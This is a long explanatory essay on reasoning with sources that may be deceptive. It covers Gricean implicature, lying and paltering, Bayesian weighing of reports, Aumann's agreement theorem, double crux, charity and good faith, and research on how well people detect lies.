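# Reasoning with sources that may be deceiving you: cooperative and adversarial inference

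## What changes when the other party is not seeking the truth?

Most of what a person knows about history, medicine or current events comes from what other people have said or written. Philosophers call such reports testimony, and they ask when a listener has good grounds for believing them. The usual advice on learning from other people, such as asking for their reasons or giving weight to their disagreement, is based on the assumption that they are also seeking the truth. But people often have other goals, such as making a sale or being acquitted of a crime. A strategic source is one that chooses what to say based on what it wants the listener to believe or do. How to learn from such sources is an old problem in philosophy and law, and psychologists and economists have since taken it up.

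Suppose someone is considering a used car, and a friend who borrowed it for a year says, "It never let me down on the motorway." The friend has no stake in the sale, so the buyer can believe this and also infer that the friend probably drove on motorways a fair amount and would have mentioned it if the car kept stalling in town. Now suppose the owner says the same thing. It may still be true, but the owner may have mentioned motorways because the trouble shows up in town, or may have driven on a motorway only twice. The buyer can no longer safely draw the extra inferences, and has some reason to doubt the statement itself.

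The buyer who listens to the friend is using cooperative inference, drawing conclusions from what someone says on the assumption that they chose it to inform you. With the owner, the buyer needs adversarial inference, which allows that the speaker may have chosen the words to mislead you or to serve their own ends. The buyer then considers lying as one of several possibilities, without presuming it.

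### How a listener learns more than the words say

The philosopher Paul Grice presented the standard account of cooperative inference in lectures in 1967. His cooperative principle is that people in a conversation contribute what its shared purpose calls for at that point. More specific maxims follow from it: speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

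A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can infer beliefs that the speaker hasn't stated. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the remark only gives the garage's location, but it would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. So the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

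A speaker can exploit the same reasoning to plant a false belief without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) includes a case in which John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." This is true, but Mary also had a date with him the night before. John assumes her answer is relevant to his question, so he wrongly concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. A listener who never went beyond the literal words would avoid this mistake, but would also miss what a helpful speaker implies, as in the example of the car with no petrol.

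### Lies and their relatives

Mary did not lie, at least on the traditional definition. To lie, on that definition, is to make a statement that you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else, and the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. The prisoner lied and told the truth by accident. (Philosophers still argue over parts of the definition, including whether a guilty witness lies when he denies a crime that everyone in court already knows he committed.)

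Deception is the broader category, and it doesn't require a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions Kant's example of a person who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. Many philosophers call only successful attempts deception. For a listener, who has to decide what to believe before finding out whether an attempt has worked, it is more useful to count failed attempts too. Deception in this sense is deliberately causing, or trying to cause, a false belief, whether by false statements or by true ones. It includes Mary's answer, which is a palter, meaning a true statement made to suggest something false.

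A speaker can also deceive by leaving things out. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada gives the example of someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend and truthfully says that the newspaper predicts good weather, but doesn't mention that the much more reliable television forecast predicts rain. The omission can leave the friend believing something false because people draw conclusions that further information would overturn. If all reasoning were like deduction in classical logic, a missing fact could only leave the friend knowing less. The newspaper forecast is filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone passed on because of the conclusion it supports.

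Some speakers do not care whether what they say is true. Caminada, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, calls this bullshit. A liar knows that the statement is false, while a bullshitter does not properly know whether it is true and mainly wants to look knowledgeable. The difference matters when a listener is trying to guess which way a report is biased. A financial adviser on commission has a reason to push the products that pay the most. An adviser paid by the hour has no such reason but does have a reason to hide ignorance, so changing the fee removes the bias without making the advice well informed.

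A procedure can also select claims without regard to whether they are true. In the blog post *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, Benquo (2017) describes a company that tests many versions of an advertisement and keeps whichever attracts the most customers, without looking into why. Nobody needs to have decided to mislead anyone, but the procedure does not favour true wording over false, and most things one could say about a product are false.

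Some speakers mislead even though they believe what they say. In self-deception, a person has good evidence against a belief but holds it anyway because it serves some purpose. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, describes a wife who has ample evidence of her husband's affair but persuades herself that he is overworked, because the truth would end the marriage. If a friend asked about him, she would answer sincerely. Honest bias may involve no motive. For example, a car's owner who has heard the same rattle every day for six years may no longer notice it.

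### Weighing a report

Bayes' rule puts all of these speakers on one scale. It is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. When the observation is a report, the two probabilities are how likely this speaker would be to make that report in each case. Both depend on the speaker's reporting rule, which is how the speaker decides what to report given what it has seen.

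Suppose four out of five cars of a certain age and price have a sound gearbox. A buyer looking at one of these cars should start with odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, that its gearbox is sound. Then somebody says, "The gearbox is fine." The table uses made-up figures to show what the buyer should conclude when each of three different speakers says this.

| Speaker | Chance of saying "fine" if it is sound | Chance of saying "fine" if it is faulty | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability that it is sound |
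|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who sometimes misjudges gearboxes | 90% | 10% | 9 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| A seller who admits to half of all faults | 100% | 50% | 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| A seller who always says "fine" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The last row, which is the most important, shows a seller who would have said "fine" whatever the condition of the gearbox. That statement gives the buyer no information about the gearbox, however confident or detailed it was, because the ratio is 1 and multiplying by 1 leaves the buyer's odds unchanged.

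The statement doesn't lower the odds that the gearbox is good, either. An untrustworthy person's "fine" is evidence of a bad gearbox only if that person is more likely to say it about a bad gearbox than about a good one. Listeners who reverse what they hear also become predictable, so a speaker can deceive them with a true statement. In a joke that the entry on lying retells, Pavel tells Trofim that he is travelling to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he believes Pavel is really going to Pinsk and said so only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk.

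In practice the buyer does not know which kind of seller this is. If the two kinds in the table are equally common, a seller with a faulty gearbox says "fine" 75% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the probability is 84%. The buyer mostly needs to know how good the friend is at judging gearboxes, but with a seller the buyer also needs to know the reporting rule, which a seller who means to deceive has good reason to hide.

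### Bias and deception

None of the figures in the table refer to what the speaker was thinking. In *Assume Bad Faith*, the blogger Zack Davis (2023) draws on the same point to argue that, for someone who only wants to know about the thing being described, the difference between bias and deception usually has no bearing on how far to change a belief. If an apple is green and you tell me it is red, I end up with a false belief whether you were lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. In both cases, the colour you report does not depend on the colour of the apple.

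The arithmetic supports this for a single report. A seller who knowingly conceals half of all gearbox faults and a seller who misses half of them out of fondness for the car will both say "fine" about every sound gearbox and about half of the faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so the buyer should end up 89% confident that the gearbox is sound with either seller.

Davis concedes that people who are merely biased will often yield to a good enough counterargument, while a conscious liar keeps lying, and tells further lies to protect the first, until someone exposes the lie in front of an audience with power over the liar. This difference matters more than it may seem, because it affects every report after the first. Suppose the buyer points to an oil stain under the car and asks again, and that an honest but biased owner of a faulty car would then look properly and admit the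 fault four times out of five. If this owner still says "fine", the second answer has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the odds that the car is sound rise from 8 to 1 to 40 to 1. A liar would say "fine" again regardless, so the second answer has a ratio of 1, which gives the buyer no new evidence and leaves the odds at 8 to 1.

Knowing a speaker's motive also helps a listener guess a reporting rule that nobody has observed. An owner who has stopped hearing a rattle may still describe the service history accurately, while one who is lying about the rattle to make a sale may lie about the service history too. Davis's claim holds when the listener already knows how the reports depend on the facts, but listeners usually don't know this about a stranger.

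### Trust by default

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how a listener should treat a speaker they know little about. David Hume held in *Of Miracles* that our only reason to believe testimony is "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". In his view, we have found by experience that reports usually match the facts, and our confidence should rise and fall with that experience. His grounds for suspicion included witnesses who contradict each other, who are few in number, or who "have an interest in what they affirm".

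Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that people start out trusting and learn from experience to trust less. He believed that nature gives people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency, which he called the principle of credulity, to believe what they hear. His best argument was that if we learned to trust by checking reports against the facts, the youngest children would be the most sceptical people and could hardly be taught anything. In fact, they believe nearly everything and grow warier as they encounter deceit.

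The modern positions descend from these two, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* covers the main objections. If believing testimony requires independent evidence that people are generally reliable, that evidence is hard to get, because checking what Alice says usually means relying on Bill. If it requires evidence about the particular speaker, it is hard to explain why a traveller may believe a stranger's directions to a hotel. But if it requires no evidence, you may believe an anonymous blogger as long as you have no reason to doubt them.

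Tyler Burge defends the most ambitious modern version of Reid's view. His acceptance principle is that a person has a right to accept as true whatever someone intelligibly presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. As Graham reconstructs the argument, intelligible speech is a sign of a rational speaker, and rationality is a sign of truth. But lying can be perfectly rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest, so even a liar with good practical reasons is not fully rational. Listeners may presume that a speaker is not failing in this way unless they have a special reason to suspect it.

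Graham's reply seems right. The function of reason may well be to give *me* true beliefs regardless of what I want to be true, but it doesn't follow that its function is also to give *you* true beliefs. Asserting something is an action, and people choose actions for practical reasons, including what they hope to gain. Graham agrees with Burge that speakers are mostly sincere, but doubts that this follows from the nature of reason. If their sincerity is instead a contingent fact about human social life, it may hold in some settings and fail in others. Benquo goes further, arguing that honest intent is a constraint on behaviour and that we should not assume any given constraint is in force without some sign of it. A commenter on Benquo's post objected that accusations of bad faith are tempting too, since people can make them on very little evidence.

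In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She grants that nobody could verify testimony as a whole, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world through simple trust. But a hearer can often get evidence about one speaker on one occasion, and she thinks this is enough. She requires the hearer to always monitor the speaker, meaning that the hearer would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness.

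Truth-default theory, a psychological account, holds that people believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on lie detection that monitoring speakers for signs of deception is no more reliable than blind trust. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, adds that social norms keep most speakers honest, so a hearer who accepts everything will mostly end up with true beliefs. Herbert concludes that monitoring is redundant if reliability is the only reason for it.

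The argument for believing people by default is good for the average conversation but much weaker for buying a car. A hearer who believes a hundred reports, five of which are lies, is right 95% of the time but is deceived by every lie. If the five lies are the reports with money at stake, the hearer can lose a lot despite that accuracy.

The car seller is an easy case for most of these philosophers. Hume treats an interest in the outcome as grounds for suspicion, Fricker thinks the buyer should watch for one, and Burge's presumption no longer holds once there is special reason to think the speaker is serving such an interest. They disagree about speakers whose interests the listener cannot see. On Burge's view, as Graham explains it, a listener who has ended up among habitual liars and has no way of noticing is still entitled to believe them. That may be right about whether the listener is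 at fault, but the listener's beliefs are still false.

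## Why do methods for honest disagreement fail against a deceiver?

People who disagree can compare how confident they are, look for the belief their dispute depends on, restate each other's arguments in the strongest form, or agree to treat each other's errors as honest mistakes. These methods help honest people who know different things. But each requires one person to rely on something only the other can know, such as how confident the other really is, and a deceiver can lie about it.

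### Exchanging probabilities

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot hold different probabilities for a claim if they meet two conditions. They must have a common prior, meaning that they would give every possibility the same probability if they had the same information. Their posteriors, the probabilities they hold after taking their own evidence into account, must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

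Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof. In every situation that remains possible given what is common knowledge, the first person assigns the claim the same probability, q₁, whatever evidence that person has seen. So q₁ must also be the claim's average probability across all these situations. The same is true of the second person's probability, q₂. Both people are averaging over the same situations with the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

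Aumann's agreement theorem is about beliefs, but people can only exchange statements, so anyone who uses it as a method has to assume that both parties report their probabilities honestly. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* includes this assumption in its statement of the theorem, which covers "honest, rational Bayesian agents".

An example of Liang's shows how the exchange works. Someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Bob and Carly want to know whether it is 3 or 4. Bob learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Carly learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or 9. Each knows what the other could have learned. The number is in fact 1, so Bob announces a probability of 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2. Carly cannot yet tell whether Bob saw 1–3 or 4–6, because he would have said 1/3 in either case. When they announce again, Bob repeats 1/3. If he had seen 4–6,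 he would have combined this with Carly's 1–4, worked out that the number was 4, and announced a probability of 1. Carly now knows he saw 1–3, so she lowers her probability to 1/3 as well.

Now suppose that Bob wants Carly to believe that the number is 3 or 4. In the second round he announces that he is certain. Carly concludes that he saw 4–6 and that the number must be 4. This lie takes her from 1/2 to complete confidence in something false, and nothing in her own information contradicts it. The method works by having her rule out every situation in which an honest partner would have said something else, but because Bob lied, she rules out the real one.

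An honest mistake can do much the same kind of damage as deception. In *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013), two traders, Anne and Bob, learn from each other's behaviour. Anne rightly tries to sell her shares on the first day, but Bob misreads a signal, and by the second day his mistake has spread to her and both are buying into a bubble.

The same failure appears in simpler cases. Suppose a listener and a partner both start at odds of 1 to 1 that a claim is true, and the partner then reports odds of 19 to 1. The listener infers that the partner has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 and moves to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. If the partner has no evidence and would have said "19 to 1" regardless, a listener who takes the number at face value still moves to 0.95, but should have stayed at 0.5, as with the seller who always says "fine".

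A more careful listener could allow for deception. Suppose an honest partner gets the 19 to 1 from a test that is right 95% of the time, while a deceiver always claims a favourable result. If one partner in ten is a deceiver, the listener should end up about 87% confident. If half are, the listener should be 65% confident.

Going back and forth for longer doesn't solve the problem, because honest people treat persistence as evidence. In a game devised by Hal Finney, two players try to guess the result of a coin toss. Each gets a private hint, knows how accurate it is, and announces a guess in each round. Suppose your hint points to tails and is 80% accurate, but your partner says heads. You know only that your partner's hint is between 50% and 100% accurate, or 75% on average, so you stay with tails. In the next round your partner says heads again. By the same reasoning, an honest partner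 would do that only with a hint that was more than 75% accurate. Such hints are 87.5% accurate on average, which is better than yours, so you should switch to heads.

Adapting an example from the economist Robin Hanson, Zack Davis asks what happens if the other player is a rock with the letter H painted on it. The rock shows heads in every round whatever you do, and a player who reasoned as above would give up a good hint because of it. Davis advises going with your own hint. A person who has decided in advance to keep saying heads gives you no more information than the rock, but is much harder to recognise.

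### Are most disagreements dishonest?

In practice, people who exchange opinions often fail to converge. Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that this reflects badly on the people involved. They first point out that Aumann's result still holds when many of its assumptions are weakened. For example, the two people don't have to be sure that they are both honest. If each thinks there is only a small chance that an assumption like this is false, the gap between their estimates should also be small.

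Honest opinions should also change unpredictably. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Alice might expect Bob to go up to 10% or 15% out of politeness. If they both met Aumann's conditions, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because her estimate reflects everything she knows and his next one would combine it with what he knows. Real people can usually predict whether the other person's next opinion will be above or below their own.

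Cowen and Hanson think the best explanation is that people start out believing they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People with such self-favouring priors can disagree forever. Whether these priors are rational is controversial, so Cowen and Hanson ask instead whether people approve of them. They conclude that people don't, because people criticise a judge who hears a case he has a stake in, or a school administrator who favours his own son for an award.

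Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest because the people involved break standards that they apply to others. These people usually don't notice, and they sincerely believe what they say. To estimate how rare the exceptions must be, the paper supposes that one person in 10,000 is an honest truth-seeker who keeps to these standards, and that two billion people each have a hundred long conversations. About a thousand pairs should then have stopped having such disagreements, but Cowen and Hanson knew of none apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships.

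The agreement theorem assumes that people share a prior, and one objection is that they don't. Cowen and Hanson accept that Bayesian reasoners with different priors can disagree. Aaronson replies that whatever made two people's priors differ, such as having different teachers, was itself an experience, so we can go back to a time before it, when their priors were the same. Eventually only genes are left, and it is hard to see why you should trust an opinion if you would have held the opposite one with different genes. This is a good reason to be less sure of your own prior, but it doesn't show that any two people who are arguing share one. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the agreement results to larger groups of people and AI systems, and it drops the assumption of a common prior because AI systems can't be expected to share one with every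 person they deal with.

Another objection is that reaching agreement takes too much communication and computation. Aaronson proved that two honest people need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, however much they know. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is around a thousand messages, though he had expected to find that the conversation would be absurdly long. He also gives a procedure for people with limited computing power, but even when ε and δ are both 1/2, his bound on the number of basic computations is more than 2^36,864, so nobody could use it. He expects that someone will find faster procedures.

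Cowen and Hanson argue that limited computing power doesn't by itself justify disagreement, because someone who knows their reasoning is unreliable should still want to average it with other people's. This seems right for two people who have a common prior and plenty of time. It doesn't cover people who stop arguing because finishing isn't worth the time, or an honest person who wrongly suspects the other is lying.

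The step from self-favouring priors to dishonesty also has a weakness. Someone may object to a judge hearing his own case because of the obvious conflict of interest, without accepting that people should never start out trusting their own reasoning more than other people's. So Cowen and Hanson make a good case that self-favouring bias is common, but a weaker case that most disagreement is dishonest, even in their sense. A listener can't infer much about lying from a failure to agree. Agreement isn't a sign of honesty either, since Bob and Carly agreed completely after Bob's lie.

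### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method that asks less of people than exchanging probabilities. Duncan Sabien describes it in *Double Crux*, and Sabien's later handbook version lists Aumann's theorem among the ideas behind it. Two people who disagree look for a more concrete question that they also disagree about, and whose answer could change either person's mind about the first. For example, one person thinks schoolchildren should wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The other opposes uniforms and thinks they don't have this effect. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about the effect, it is a double crux, and they can look for evidence about it together.

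The method relies on each person saying truthfully what would change their mind, which nobody else can check at the time. A deceiver can therefore name a false crux. Suppose the seller of a used car says, "If the mileage were high, I'd agree that the price is too high," already knowing that the mileage is low. The buyer checks the mileage and feels obliged to accept the price, although the seller would have asked the same price even if the mileage had been high. A deceiver can also choose a crux that is impractical to test, or produce a new one whenever a test goes against them.

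The buyer's honesty also helps a deceptive seller. Sabien observes that people in ordinary arguments have a reason to hide the structure of their beliefs, because it makes their opponents' attacks miss. Double crux asks both people to reveal that structure. This saves honest people a lot of time, because neither has to sit through a long proof of something that wouldn't change their mind. But a buyer who says, "I'd take it if it weren't for that oil stain," has told the seller which fault to explain away and that the others need no explanation.

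Sabien lists good faith and a desire for the truth among the prerequisites. He also describes a weak version for when only one person is trying to use the method, perhaps against an angry opponent. That person goes first, laying out their own belief structure and showing how someone could prove them wrong. This may calm an opponent who is hostile but honest. Against a deceiver, going first is a mistake, because the deceiver hears all your cruxes before committing to any of their own.

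Double crux can expose a partner who cannot name anything that would change their mind, which shows that further argument is unlikely to help. A fluent deceiver will avoid exposure by naming something plausible.

### Charity and good faith

Under the principle of charity, when someone's words could mean several things, you choose the meaning that makes them most reasonable. Steelmanning goes further, in that you construct the best argument you can for the other person's view, even if they gave a worse one. Sabien's case for good faith also supports these habits. He argues that people who are wrong are usually partly right, and that ordinary arguments throw away the part that was right. He compares people who disagree to explorers of a large maze who can each see only some of the passages.

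A charitable listener assumes that a vague or weak argument is a poor version of a better one. If the seller says that the car has been "well looked after", a charitable buyer takes this to mean regular servicing, because the phrase would be odd for a car that had only been washed. The buyer has supplied a claim that the seller never made, and if the engine fails, the seller can say that the remark was about the paintwork.

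A buyer who steelmans helps the seller even more, by supplying better arguments than the seller gave. After hearing a poor argument for the price, the buyer might reflect that this model holds its value and that its parts are cheap. These points may be true and worth knowing. But if the buyer only does this for conclusions that the seller has put forward, the buyer ends up with good arguments for buying the car and no equally good arguments against. The buyer also loses the clue that the seller's argument was poor, since a seller who had a better one would probably have used it.

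Assuming good faith means being charitable about people's motives as well as their words. Sabien describes it as being sceptical by default of apparent evidence that the other person is bad, because people easily convince themselves that they have such evidence when they don't. His essay *truth or dare* describes how a man he calls Mitchell replied to one of his comments with an insult, and justified it by pointing to an earlier exchange in which he thought Sabien had manipulated him. By Sabien's account, Mitchell had misread that exchange too, so each hostile interpretation rested on the one before it. Mitchell never did anything that could have shown whether Sabien was being malicious or just clumsy.

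A deceiver can exploit good faith when the listener applies it to each incident separately. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a seller is slanting the facts, and then catches the seller in an error that makes the car look better. If an unbiased seller's errors favor the car half the time, and a slanting seller makes just as many errors but all in the car's favor, the likelihood ratio is 2. Five such errors in a row raise the odds of slanting from 1:19 to 32:19, or about 63%. A buyer who forgives every error and starts again from 5% never gets above 10%. The buyer should stop taking the seller's statements at face value after such a run, even though the errors alone don't show whether the seller is lying or honestly biased.

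### Can distrust make itself true?

Sabien thinks that calculations like this miss the main benefit of trust. In *truth or dare* he argues that people's expectations about others tend to come true. Someone who has been hurt becomes guarded. Their guardedness makes other people hostile or anxious, and relaxed, generous people stop inviting them to things. The people still around them really are less trustworthy, as they expected. People who expect kindness tend to attract it and to find each other.

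Sabien illustrates the harm with a game called a stag hunt. A player can use 2 units to hunt a rabbit and get 3 back, whatever the others do. Hunting a stag takes 5 units and returns 10 if everyone joins in and nothing otherwise. A player with exactly 5 units who joins a failed hunt has nothing left, so can't even hunt a rabbit. A slight doubt about the others is therefore enough to make a poor player choose rabbit, and then no one gets the stag. He also warns that deep cynicism is almost impossible to disprove from the inside, because a kind act is also what a clever manipulator would do.

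In the essay, Sabien singles out Davis as someone readers should not trust for advice about productive discussion. He grants that Davis's defensive habits suit an environment full of liars, but thinks recommending them "utterly destroys the possibility of building something Better".

Davis replied in January 2026 that finding out the truth is different from sharing housework. Housemates can trade favours, such as taking turns with the dishes, because their interests partly conflict. But a factual question has only one right answer, and you should believe another person's report only to the extent that it depends on that answer, as you would a barometer reading. Davis thinks most persistent disagreements are disguised conflicts, in which at least one person acts as if they had some goal other than the truth, often without realising it. If two such people try to be more cooperative, each may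 give in to the other's bias.

In Davis's model, Jade and Ruby look at a series of grey objects. Jade wrongly sees 20% of non-green things as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20% of non-red things as red. So Jade thinks that 20% of the objects are green and none are red, while Ruby thinks that 20% are red and none are green. Someone then advises them to trust each other more. Ruby asks Jade to defer to her only when Jade denies that something is red, and Jade asks Ruby to defer only when Ruby denies that something is green. If they both give way, they will agree that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red, though all of them are grey. To get the right answer, Jade has to refuse to take Ruby's word and insist on comparing the objects with colour swatches.

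The model shows that mutual concessions can add two people's errors together, but not that trust itself is the problem. Ruby's bias never makes her see green, so she is a reliable judge of green, and Jade is an equally reliable judge of red. If each deferred to the other on the colour they themselves tend to imagine, they would correctly conclude that everything was grey. They go wrong because each defers to the other's biased reports. To do better, they would have to know which way each person is biased, and a deceiver would try to hide this.

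Commenters on Davis's reply objected that reporting your beliefs honestly is itself a form of cooperation. Someone in a real contest has no reason to reveal what they know and some reason to mislead. A barometer gives the same readings whether or not anyone trusts it, but a person may stop volunteering information to a listener who treats everything they say as suspect. Davis's comparison leaves out Sabien's valid point that distrust can reduce how many honest reports a listener gets in future.

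This still doesn't settle how much a listener should believe a report they have already received, and Davis seems right about that. Sabien's evidence for the feedback loop comes mostly from his own experience and that of people he knows. Davis accepts that the loop sometimes operates but suspects that much of the difference between trusting and distrustful groups comes from how trustworthy their members already were. Sabien's advice also assumes that people can tell who is trustworthy. If someone playing truth or dare has bad intentions, he advises leaving or sending them away, and he says the game is for celebrating safety a group already has.

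### Steps that work without trust

Parts of all four methods still work when you don't know whether the other person is honest. When comparing opinions, it helps to ask for the evidence behind a number, even with honest people. In another of Liang's examples, two people both announce a probability of 1/2 and stop because they agree, although combining their evidence would have shown that the claim was certainly true. Asking for evidence also helps with a possible deceiver, because you can examine a garage receipt and judge for yourself how strongly it supports the claim, which you can't do with a bare "19 to 1". But the other person may still have picked out the one receipt that looks good.

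In double crux, you can find your own crux without your partner's help. Sabien recommends that people look for their cruxes separately and write them down before comparing them. Both precautions make it harder for a deceiver to invent a crux to suit yours, provided that neither person sees the other's list first. Sabien also recommends turning a crux into something observable. If a buyer's decision really depends on the state of the gearbox, an independent mechanic's report should settle it even if the seller was only pretending to care. A test of the seller's stated crux shouldn't change the buyer's mind unless it also bears on the buyer's own doubts.

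Charitable interpretation still helps you work out what someone is claiming, as long as you then ask them to confirm it. If a car seller only hints at regular servicing, you can ask, "Do you mean that a garage serviced it every year?" A yes is either true or false, and makes it harder for the seller to say later that they were only talking about the paintwork. You can also safely steelman a deceiver's position if you check the resulting argument yourself and put the same effort into the opposite case.

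A listener can show good faith by staying polite and avoiding accusations, while still tracking whether the speaker's errors tend to favor one side. Sabien complained that Mitchell never looked for anything that would distinguish malice from clumsiness, and Davis wants Jade to fetch the swatches for much the same reason. Both want a check whose result doesn't depend on the other person's goodwill. For many claims, such as what a witness saw when nobody else was there, no such check exists, and the listener has to judge the speaker instead.

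## Can people or machines tell when they are being lied to?

When people can't check a claim, they are only slightly better than chance at telling from the speaker's face, voice or wording whether it is a lie. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1940s, usually by showing people short recordings of strangers and asking which ones are lying. The methods that work better mostly focus the listener on what the speaker says and how well it fits with other evidence.

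### What 54% accuracy is worth

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers, half of them lying, who spoke for a little under a minute. The judges had no training or equipment and could not check anything. On average they were right 54% of the time. They correctly judged 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

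These judges label about 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, that verdict raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 12%. Out of 1,000 such statements, a judge would label about 400 as lies, and about 350 of those would be true.

Someone who believed all 1,000 statements would be right 90% of the time, while the judge would be right about 60% of the time. Michaelian uses figures like these to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than blind trust. Where lies are rare, judges would probably accuse people less often than they do in a laboratory. They would then be right more often, but no better at telling a liar from an honest person.

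Across studies, judges differed more in how suspicious they were than in how skilled. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more true statements. No group in the pooled studies averaged above 73% accuracy, and the extreme results came mostly from studies with few judgements, where luck matters more. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, so a listener has no reason to give extra weight to someone who feels sure that a speaker is lying.

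Paying people for accuracy doesn't help much either. In an experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and viewers earned money for judging them correctly but still did not do much better than chance. The students had expected viewers to do better, believing 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones.

### Why accuracy is so low

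*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) starts from two proposed explanations for why people fail to detect lies, that they look for the wrong signs and that there are few good signs to find. People do look for some wrong signs. All over the world they believe that liars avoid eye contact, although studies have found almost no connection between lying and eye contact.

The shortage of good signs seems to be the bigger problem. Researchers measure a sign's usefulness with *d*, the difference between the averages for liars and honest people divided by how much individuals vary. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behavioural signs whose median *d* was 0.10. If a sign of that strength follows the usual bell curve, someone who used it perfectly would be right about 52% of the time.

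People's words reveal lies somewhat better than their behaviour does. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, tested whether people who know such signs are better at spotting lies. They asked 246 people about 17 features of wording and content, 10 of which earlier research had linked to honesty or lying. As a group, the participants recognised only two of the 10. They were split almost evenly on whether liars give more details or fewer.

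Each participant then judged four true and four false stories about a bad experience. Those who knew more about the signs found the true stories slightly more credible, but they were no better at recognising the false ones. It made no difference whether people watched a video, heard the audio or read a transcript. Overall, participants judged 38% of the false stories and 41% of the true ones to be lies. The likelihood ratio is about 0.94, so an accusation was almost no evidence of whether a story was false.

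A combination of signs can be more misleading than a single sign. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people respond to a speaker's overall manner, such as seeming confident or friendly, and that many people's manner doesn't match their honesty. Some honest people, including some autistic people, come across as deceptive, and some liars come across as sincere every time, so a listener who relies on manner will keep misjudging both.

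Judges also show truth bias, the tendency to call statements true more often than false, whether or not they are. In Bond and DePaulo's data, they called about 57% of statements true. This explains why they recognised more truths than lies, but not why their overall accuracy was 54%. When half the statements are lies, a judge who can't tell lies from truths will be right half the time whether trusting or suspicious, so truth bias mostly determines which mistakes the judge makes.

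### Truth-default theory

In *Truth Default Theory*, a summary of the theory he devised, Levine writes that until something triggers suspicion, the possibility of a lie usually "does not even come to mind". He first thought of truth bias as lazy thinking, but now considers it a sensible adaptation that is usually good for people, because communication depends on trust and most people are honest most of the time.

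*How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) sets out the theory's main propositions. People lie when the truth would get in the way of their goals, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Listeners start to doubt a speaker when they notice a motive for lying, a suspicious manner, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. If the doubt is strong enough, they examine the claim more closely. Accurate detection usually comes later, from outside evidence or a confession, rather than from watching the speaker.

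Levine's evidence includes a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues, who asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. Information from other people exposed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and unprompted confessions 8%, while some combination of these exposed others. The students discovered only about 15% of the lies when they heard them, and took more than a week to discover 40%. Masip and Sánchez combined four such studies and found that 82% of the clues people reported came from something other than the liar's behaviour.

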